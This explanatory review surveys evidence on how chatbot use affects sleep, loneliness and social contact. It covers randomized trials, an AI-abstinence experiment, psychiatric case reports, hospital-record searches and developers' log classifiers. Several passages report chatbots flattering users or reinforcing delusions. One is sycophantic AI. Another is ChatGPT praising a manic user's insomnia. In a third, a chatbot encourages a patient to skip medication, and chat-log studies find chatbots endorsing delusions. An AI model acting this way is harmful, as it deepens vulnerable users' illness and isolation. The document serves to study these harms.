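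Topic had a small effect on emotional health, which was 0.06 SD worse among people who discussed emotional matters than among those who discussed policy. To test whether the emotional conversations did harm or the policy conversations did good, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. The policy group was better off than the single-conversation group, and the emotional group was no worse off. But the researchers did not randomly divide people between the month-long and single-conversation trials, so the groups might have differed anyway. This weakens the claim that a month of conversation brought no benefit, but it does not affect the comparison between versions.

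*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the AI was sycophantic, meaning that it readily affirmed what users already thought. Across five studies with 3,075 people, sycophantic AI immediately gave users the kind of support they associate with close friends and family. In the longest study, after three weeks with sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to go to it for personal advice as to friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When given a choice, most people preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

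A developer who tracked only how often people met their friends might miss this effect. Someone who finds her friends more tiring than her chatbot may keep having dinner with them for months, out of habit or loyalty, and her phone would record no change. A three-week trial would end long before she started cancelling, if she ever did.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

To measure the effect of using an AI, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use it, and they have to decide what that group should do instead. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks and sent time-stamped screenshots as proof.

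Among the 155 people who finished, the researchers found no significant differences in loneliness or social health, a questionnaire score that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. A trial this small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, so it would probably have missed one of 0.1 SD. The comparison group played word games, and ten minutes of Wordle would take as much time from friends as ten minutes with Replika, so the trial can't detect any effect of that lost time. It measures only the effect of chatting with a companion rather than doing a puzzle.

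The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Talking to Replika may have left them wanting more company, or the result may be due to chance, since the researchers compared several outcomes on several days.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had done more good for their relationships, but they scored no differently on the social health questionnaire. Users' answers about whether a chatbot has improved their social lives may therefore mostly reflect how they feel about the chatbot.

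UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial that assigned each of 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot that played an encouraging friend, or writing a single sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. So chatbot use that is harmless compared with doing nothing can still leave people worse off if it takes time they could have spent getting to know someone.

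In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), 12,365 people took part. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they rated their conversations as pleasant.

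The *Pre-Analysis Plan* set out competing predictions in advance. Talking to an AI might help people cope and so bring them closer to others, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems and take the place of company. The results fit the pessimistic predictions. The researchers' questions about social contact were also more concrete than most. They asked how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past seven days, and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. People can misremember such details, but these questions leave less room for interpretation than asking how lonely someone feels.

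The harm may have been small even if it was statistically significant, because the researchers planned a sample large enough to detect effects of about 0.06 SD. The control group also had no daily task, so the harm may have come from thinking about personal concerns every day for a month, which people could also do by writing in a diary. A comparison group that kept a journal, like UBC's, would have helped to test this.

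People might also react differently to conversations they choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another 28-day trial, in which some people had to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT and others could discuss anything. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the first group but less than 10% in the second, so assigning personal conversations produces a lot of emotional talk that people would not otherwise have sought. As the title implies, support that people did not choose was not as good. The French results may therefore be a poor guide to people like Joan, who talk to an assistant at night because they want to.

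Experiments also suggest that chatbots relieve loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton describes the experiments behind *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. Talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. In a further study, people who chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week reported similar benefits.

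These results may well be compatible with the French ones. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's mood was better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but that the benefit shrank over the month and did not extend to emotional health. A chatbot could cheer people up every evening and leave them no better off, or worse off, by the end of the month. A developer who asked users how they felt at the end of each chat would prefer the warmest version for reasons that have little to do with how users' lives are going.

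### Two weeks without AI

Assigning AI to people shows what happens to new or reluctant users. Zhao and colleagues instead studied people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid them to stop. From May to July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

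About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tests whether an assistant can affect people's social lives by helping with practical tasks, such as spreadsheets and recipes, rather than by providing company.

The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated here from the published effects and p-values.

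| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI (SD) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Number of interactions, daily reports | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Time spent socialising, daily reports | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
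| Time spent working, daily reports | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |

People who gave up AI became less lonely and saw more people in person. In their daily reports, the average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the difference grew significantly over the two weeks. The abstract's claim that they spent significantly more time socialising is therefore only partly right.

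Zhao and colleagues think that people turned to each other for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, but only 7.7% of the written responses about their social lives were of this kind. More people (18.8%) described seeking out company or conversation in general, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. The largest group (42.3%) noticed little or no change. Asking people for help instead of AI may therefore be part of the explanation, but perhaps only a small part.

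The effect did not depend on how much time people said they had been spending with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. Perhaps long-standing users had built more of their routines around AI. They may also have differed from newer users in other ways, since account age was not randomly assigned. Either way, the finding casts doubt on using daily time spent with AI to identify the users most at risk.

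### Testing the results

The trial found no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being, but it was too small to establish Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that AI affects people's social lives without affecting their mood. It had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the fall in loneliness it found. In the survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in emotional state was 0.08 SD, with a range of roughly −0.07 to 0.22. Giving up AI could therefore have made people's mood slightly worse, or improved it by twice as much as it reduced their loneliness.

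Given its size, the trial also provides stronger evidence that loneliness fell than of how much it fell. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single survey would have, but it still had to exceed about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial could have detected it only by overestimating it.

A more serious worry is that participants knew whether they had been asked to give up ChatGPT. Someone who has gone without it for two weeks may expect to feel more connected to other people. If she also answers daily questions about how many people she has talked to, she may after a while start counting the neighbour she greeted on the stairs. The control group answered the same questions but hadn't given up ChatGPT, so they had less reason to expect a change.

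Zhao and colleagues' data allow a partial check on self-reports. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had given up AI for 14 days reported spending less time with AI than the control group did, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in time, messages or sessions. If people overstated how much they had cut back, they might also have overstated how much better they felt.

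The mismatch also has more innocent explanations. The records covered only ChatGPT, so they would have missed any cutback in the use of other assistants, and the estimate for logged time was too imprecise to rule out a large fall. If people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have reported better moods as well. The social effects also grew steadily over the two weeks, which looks more like a change in habits than a wish to please, since that wish should have been there from the first day.

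Dropout is another possible source of error. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The bonuses probably contributed to this difference, because participants could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, the control group would look lonelier than it was.

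For a simple comparison of the people who finished, it is possible to work out how different the missing people would need to be. About 11.7% of the control group left but would have stayed if they had been in the two-week group, where 85.9% finished. To produce the whole difference in loneliness, their loneliness would have had to fall further than that of the remaining controls by

0.099 ÷ (11.7 / 85.9) = 0.73 SD

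That is a large gap for two weeks, so dropout is unlikely to explain the entire result, though a gap half as large would explain half of it.

Zhao and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They had the control group give up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. They registered their main hypotheses beforehand, and corrected the results on social contact and support for the number of outcomes they tested. They repeated the analysis using only the first and last surveys, giving more weight to people who resembled those who had dropped out. The estimates were similar in size and direction, and leaving out demographic characteristics made little difference.

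These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one choice of statistical model. They help less with the other problems, because weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences and statistical models cannot be used to determine whether people were less lonely or only reported being less lonely.

About 19% of the people in the two-week group who finished the trial broke the rules at least once or admitted to using AI. This probably made the measured effect smaller than the effect of complete abstinence. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to an assistant every night and would refuse that offer might gain more from a break, or might find it much harder.

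The trial also did not measure sleep. Participants answered eleven short daily surveys on their emotional state, work and social contact. An added question each morning about sleep could have shown whether they slept longer without AI.

### Comparison with giving up Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have been running deactivation experiments on social media for longer than on AI. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' subjective well-being improved by about 0.09 SD. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone.

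*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes two much larger experiments, run before the 2020 US election with about 35,000 people in total. Some participants gave up one of the platforms for six weeks, while the control group gave it up for only the first week. Zhao and colleagues adapted this design. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram.

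The fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI is about as large as the gain in well-being after four weeks without Facebook. This suggests that 0.10 SD is a believable size for an effect of this kind. It does not show that AI and Facebook are equally bad for people, because the two trials measured different outcomes.

Emotional state allows a closer comparison between the AI trial and the social media trials. Giving up Facebook or Instagram had effects far too small for a trial of 625 people to detect reliably. If giving up AI improved people's emotional state as much as giving up Facebook did, Zhao and colleagues would most likely have found no significant effect, as they did. Ruling out an effect of that size would take thousands of people in each group.

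### What the trials measured

All the outward signals in these trials are self-reported, and none of the AI trials reported results on sleep. The closest measure is probably the item on waking up feeling fresh and rested in the WHO-5, the well-being questionnaire that Kirk and colleagues used.

| Trial | What the researchers assigned | Outward signals | How they measured them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or one of two voices, and type of conversation, for four weeks | Loneliness, social interaction | Questionnaires |
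| Kirk and colleagues | Five degrees of relationship-seeking, and topic, for four weeks | Mood, depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties | Questionnaires before and after the month, mood ratings before and after each chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic AI, for three weeks in the longest study | Satisfaction with social interactions | Self-reports |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games for three weeks | Loneliness, social health | Four surveys |
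| UBC | A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal for two weeks | Loneliness | Self-reports |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15-minute chats, daily for a week in one study | Loneliness | Self-reports |
| Fréget and colleagues | A daily personal conversation with AI, or life as usual, for four weeks | Loneliness, mood, meals alone, meetings with friends and relatives | Surveys at the start and end |
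| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Loneliness, emotional state, in-person contact, time socialising | Repeated surveys and daily experience sampling |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Four weeks without Facebook, or life as usual | Well-being, time with friends and family | Surveys and text-message questions |
| Allcott and colleagues (2026) | Six weeks or one week without Facebook or Instagram | Happiness, depression, anxiety | Surveys |

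## Clinical cases and patient records in which sleep and social life changed

Most trials are too small to detect severe but rare harm. If an AI system triggered a psychotic illness in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 users would have an 82% chance of including no cases. Even if each affected person lost four hours of sleep a night, the average loss across all users would be less than two seconds. Such harm is easier to find in psychiatric wards, which admit people who are already seriously ill.

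Doctors who see something unusual may publish a case report, which describes one patient's history, symptoms, treatment and recovery. It can include details that surveys leave out, such as what medication a patient was taking the week she stopped sleeping. But it can't show how often such cases occur or what would have happened if the patient hadn't used a chatbot. Doctors choose which cases to write up, and they probably prefer striking ones.

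### Four patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first published cases of psychosis linked to a chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite strong evidence against them. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had a history of depression and anxiety and took a stimulant for ADHD, but had never been psychotic. She first used ChatGPT after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She then spent another sleepless night asking it whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but also told her that she was not crazy and that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate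 with him.

Her delusions resolved with treatment but returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she was using ChatGPT heavily again, and she had slept little because of air travel. Pierre and colleagues note that this time her delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Sleep loss therefore seems at least as important as what the chatbot wrote, although she was also taking the stimulant before both episodes.

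*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a slower decline, more like Joan's. A 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history began using a chatbot for emotional support about a year before she sought treatment. Her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She talked less to her husband, withdrew from other people and became chronically short of sleep. Eventually she believed that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. She recovered over several weeks with medication, more sleep and less chatbot use. She was also caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, which could also have reduced her sleep and social contact. Early on, she felt that the chats improved her mood, so an AI developer tracking mood would at first have concluded that the chatbot was helping her.

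*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a third patient, a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. They had found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot. But she also had a family history of mood disorders, probably had a virus and had been drinking energy drinks. Her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

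In the fourth case, *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already socially withdrawn and believed that online media contained coded messages for him. After he had started treatment, he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, which encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. Because he withdrew before he used the chatbot heavily, that use can't explain why he first withdrew, but it may have delayed his recovery. A measure of social contact would probably miss this kind of harm, because he was already seeing few people.

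### Lost sleep as cause, symptom and opportunity

Sleep deprivation can lead to hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people (Brás, Costa and colleagues, 2022, *ONLY IN DREAMS*). It can also trigger mania, a state of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood. Pierre and colleagues think Ms. A may have had a manic psychosis fuelled partly by lack of sleep. A chatbot that kept a vulnerable person awake could therefore contribute to an illness even if everything it wrote was sensible.

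Lost sleep is a symptom of mania, often an early one. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who slept about five hours in total over six nights after taking several drugs. During this time he had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT about his "spiritual awakening". The chatbot at one point advised him to get enough sleep, but when he reported insomnia, it told him he was "glowing from the inside out". His doctors listed reduced sleep among the symptoms of a manic episode and considered the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot.

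Being awake also gives people more time to use a chatbot, especially at 3 am, when their friends are asleep. Someone with early mania may therefore chat for hours without it affecting her sleep. Or lost sleep and long chats may worsen each other, as they might for Joan.

A developer could make the assistant less engaging late at night, but that might make little difference to someone who is awake because she is manic and needs a doctor.

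### What dated records could establish

Chat logs and wearables could at least replace people's memories as evidence of what came first. Suppose Joan had worn a watch since the summer. If her sleep began to shorten two weeks before her first late chat, late chats did not start the decline, though they might have made it worse. The records could also show whether she went to bed at 11 and lay awake for two hours before opening the app, or chatted from 11 until 1 and then fell asleep. A watch might miss this difference, though, by recording the two hours of lying awake as sleep.

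Even a perfect record of whether long chats or sleep loss came first would not show what caused the sleep loss. Someone who is becoming manic may grow talkative before she starts sleeping less, so her long chats would appear to cause the sleep loss when the mania caused both.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's next ones, even after accounting for what the user had already written. A statistical model that included this influence fit the chats much better than one without it.

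Users had a stronger immediate influence on the chatbot than it had on them, but the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns compared with 0.46. The chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it for longer still, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns, so once it had endorsed a delusion it tended to continue.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of prediction is necessary for causation but does not prove it. Suppose a user is becoming more delusional and the chatbot merely echoes her. The language model that the researchers used to label messages missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. Because the chatbot's echoes reflect her state of mind, they could partly make up for those missed messages and help predict what she writes next, even if they have no effect on her.

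The analysis also measured time in messages rather than hours, so it can't show how the chats affected sleep. Moore and colleagues add that logs often omit part of a person's chat history, and theirs came without official diagnoses or records of how people's health changed. None of the case reports described here includes sleep data from a wearable. Such data would have been especially useful for the 13-year-old, whose chats began nearly three months before her week without sleep.

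### Searching patient records

Researchers can also search the records of a whole hospital system instead of relying on the cases that doctors choose to publish. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the search covered more than ten million clinical notes and allowed for misspellings such as "ChatGBT". It found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, from the records of 126 patients.

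Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 cases. Others involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or possible mania. The researchers also identified 32 patients who used chatbots in potentially constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Clinicians have more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it provided company, so these counts do not show that harm is more common than benefit.

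In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report a larger search, covering 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients whose chatbot use seemed unrelated to their illness.

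Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. It is also possible that clinicians question new patients more closely about what they were doing before they fell ill. The researchers judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

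### Why the counts are not rates

The Danish count comes to 0.07% of patients and the Tennessee count to 0.013%. The Danish count included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, while the Tennessee count covered only psychosis, so the two rates can't be directly compared as measures of how often chatbots harm patients.

Neither figure is the share of chatbot users who come to harm. Both divide by all patients, including those who have never used a chatbot, and count only harm that a patient mentioned and a clinician wrote down. Suppose a fifth of the Danish patients used chatbots and the notes captured one case of harm in ten. The rate among users would then be

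380 / 10,800 = 3.5%

or fifty times the original figure. But if most of the 38 patients would have got worse anyway, the number whom chatbots actually harmed could be close to zero.

Østergaard expects that many more cases have gone undetected. The Danish search found more cases over time, but he thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

Coincidence alone would also produce many cases. Suppose two people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that would be 180,000 people a year, and some of them would have been chatting with it late into the night beforehand. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis also cannot distinguish these people from those its chatbot has harmed.

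### What users and their families noticed

Some people who are harmed do not see a psychiatrist. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. About half came from users and the rest from relatives, partners, friends and others. Four reports described deaths by suicide. The Human Line Project also supplied some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

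The reports mentioned social isolation in 57% of cases and lost sleep in 16%. This doesn't show that isolation was more common, because the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about isolation but none about sleep. About 84% of their reports mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of users' own reports. The direct question may explain some of that gap. Relatives may also notice withdrawal more because they are the people someone is withdrawing from.

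Lost sleep was easier to identify than delusions. When two clinicians read the same report, their agreement was 0.80 on lost sleep and 0.52 on delusions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how mental health risks develop during chatbot use, suggests that disrupted sleep and withdrawal may precede a more serious decline. If so, these changes could be useful warnings, but only to people who know how to interpret them.

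NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, was looking for work in the autumn of 2024, after leaving her job and spending the summer travelling. Her parents noticed that she was sleeping badly. She told them about her disrupted sleep and anxiety, and they thought the job search explained both. By Thanksgiving she was describing herself as depressed. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

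Months later, her best friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry about what she was going through. Her parents, best friend and human therapist had all been unaware of how serious it was.

Her parents' explanation was reasonable and may have been partly right. A watch could have measured her sleep more precisely without showing that the job search was only part of the cause. Location data might have been even less useful, because almost everyone moves around less after a summer of travel.

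NPR reports that Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, believes the chatbot kept Rottenberg from opening up to other people. If Reiley is right, a count of Rottenberg's social contacts might not have shown this, because her daughter still had a therapist and a close friend.

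## What developers already see in their own records

A developer can see that Joan is up late without data from her watch, because every message she sends is timestamped. Usage logs, a developer's records of when, how long and for what people use its system, cover all users, not only the few who join a study, but they record only one activity in a person's day.

### What a log contains and leaves out

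The table lists some of what Joan's log might contain and why each entry is ambiguous.

| In the log | What it could suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at 1:40 am | A late bedtime | A night shift, or a trip to another time zone |
| Sessions of 90 minutes instead of 20 | Less time with other people | A new project at work |
| A shorter gap between the last message at night and the first in the morning | Less sleep | A new habit of asking about the weather on waking |
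| Three days without messages | A weekend with friends | Illness, or a switch to another chatbot |
| More chats about a breakup | Low mood | A friend's breakup, or a novel in progress |
| "I haven't slept" | Lost sleep | A joke, or a song lyric to translate |

The gaps are the most useful of these for measuring sleep. If Joan sends her last message at 1:35 am and her next at 7:20, she slept for at most 5 hours 45 minutes, provided nobody else uses her account. That is a firmer conclusion than most phone data allow. But for someone who writes at 9 pm and then at noon, the limit is 15 hours, which rules out almost nothing. The measure works only for people who use the assistant just before and just after they sleep. The gaps also shrink as people use the assistant more. If a new version were good at planning mornings, more people would open it on waking, and the average gap would fall even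 if everyone slept as long as before.

Logs also omit use of other chatbots. If Joan starts spending her nights on a rival's companion app, the first developer will see her sessions become shorter and end earlier, as if she had recovered. Logs may also lack basic facts about users. When Jason Phang and colleagues studied ChatGPT's logs for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, they lacked users' gender and earlier experience with AI because ChatGPT did not collect them. Developers may not keep the text for long, either. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, retains Claude.ai conversations for a limited period, so to study a trend over a year it had to use conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

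Most of what happens to Joan offline will also be missing from the records unless she mentions it. People seldom talk to ChatGPT about their relationships, as Zhao and colleagues note, so many users who are losing touch with friends will probably never bring it up.

### Counting statements without reading the chats

Developers have a language model read each conversation and answer a fixed question about it, rather than searching for keywords. A search for "haven't slept", meant to count users losing sleep, would miss "up till four again" and include song lyrics that contain the phrase.

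Phang and colleagues wrote 25 such questions, for example whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. It starts with five broad questions, on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, and answers the narrower questions related to each only if it answered yes to the broad one. This saves a lot of computing, because most chats contain little emotion. The researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that no staff read the chats and that the system kept the labels but not the text. A developer could add a question about lost sleep in the same way.

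Longer conversations are more likely to be falsely labelled as emotional. If a classifier wrongly labels one message in 200, and one labelled message is enough for the whole conversation to count as emotional, a chat of 10 messages has a 5% chance of a false label and a chat of 100 messages has a 39% chance. Joan's long nights would look more emotional than her short evenings even if she wrote only about spreadsheets. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and in their study of ChatGPT's logs they used a model to classify each conversation as a whole.

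Counting conversations can also exaggerate how many people have a problem, because one sleepless user may have thirty chats in a month. In a study of personal advice, Anthropic started with 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users.

Someone has to check the labels against human judgement. OpenAI used a small set of internal examples for this. In one of its analyses, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on conversations that users had chosen to share, such as by submitting feedback. People tend to send feedback on unusually good or bad chats, so a classifier could do well on these and still make more mistakes on ordinary ones. Outsiders can rarely check counts based on these labels, though Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which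 three outside groups designed studies of aggregate data.

Even a perfect classifier would count only what users choose to write, which depends partly on the assistant. Suppose 2% of users sleep badly each week with both the old and new versions of an assistant. One in twenty of those users mentions it to the old version. The new version is warmer and asks more questions, so one in ten mentions it. The share of all users who mention bad sleep doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, although nobody is sleeping worse. This is a serious problem for comparing versions, because the versions most likely to differ in their effect on users are also likely to differ in how much users tell them.

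### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known counts of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column of the table applies them to the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed earlier that month.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
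|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. On these figures, the number of users showing at least one sign could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to nearly 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

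Some of the 560,000 may not have been looking for mental health help, though Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described them as people turning to ChatGPT for it. Someone with possible signs of mania might be asking for a business plan, and might feel better than she has in years.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides for identifying each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often such conversations occurred. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot, and that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

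A small change in a classifier's error rate can greatly change the estimated number of users in crisis. Suppose 0.05% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else. It will flag 0.07% of users, three-sevenths of them by mistake. If someone then rewrites the classifier's instructions and the rate of wrong flags rises to 0.06%, the estimate rises to 0.10%. Among 800 million users, that is an extra 240,000 people who seem to be in crisis.

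Clinicians could estimate how many flagged conversations are false alarms by reading a sample of them. Missed cases are harder to count. Even if the system had missed as many people as it caught, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include only about four of them. OpenAI gives neither error rate in its announcement. It says that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be comparable, so a different figure a year later would not necessarily mean that users were doing better or worse.

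### Why a share of users is not an effect

Even an exact count would not separate the people whom ChatGPT has harmed from those who would have been in crisis anyway. The share of users in crisis can also fall without anyone getting better. This would happen if employers signed up ten million healthy office workers, or if a new version responded so coldly to people in distress that they stopped writing. A version that persuaded them to keep talking, and eventually to see a doctor, could raise the share because they would stay in the count for longer.

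OpenAI's announcement contains other figures that are closer to an evaluation of the system. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. Anthropic similarly found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. Developers need such comparisons between versions, but these ones cover only what the models write. They don't measure whether fewer bad replies led anyone to sleep longer or see more of their friends. Experts also don't always agree on what a bad reply is. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

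### Matching ChatGPT logs to users' answers

A developer can learn more by surveying users and matching the answers to those users' logs. Phang and colleagues did this with 4,076 survey responses from users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Heavy users gave 1,743 of the responses, and a random sample of users gave the rest. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the feature's top 1,000 users by number of messages on at least one day.

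The survey had eleven questions, mostly on how people regarded ChatGPT, such as whether they considered it a friend. One asked whether using it had changed their desire to interact with others. The comparison between answers and chats covered only about 400 people because it was limited to respondents who held over 80% of their conversations in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection in their chats and sought support more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers work as intended, but it concerns people's relationship with ChatGPT, not their sleep or social contact.

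Averages can mislead because a few users differ greatly from the rest. In the logs of about 6,000 heavy users, most almost never triggered a typical classifier, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also fitted a straight line to each person's daily results to see whether emotional content was increasing. It was flat or falling for most people but rose steadily for a few.

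Joan would probably be among those few. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether such increases came from the model's behaviour or from events in people's lives. A breakup in October would produce much the same increase as a more engaging version of the model that month.

Their results on voice also show how easily a developer could misjudge a feature from logs alone. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. A developer who saw only this could easily have concluded that voice made conversations more emotional. But in the accompanying trial, which assigned participants to voice or text at random, the chatbot's own messages contained emotional cues more often in text. Perhaps people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, though the results may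 also differ because the trial's participants were unlike ordinary users and most had never used voice before.

### Well-being among Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) examined people's lives more directly. In March, 2,192 Claude users answered questions about their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew their own minds, and 624 of them answered again in September. Anthropic compared their answers with their actual use of Claude.

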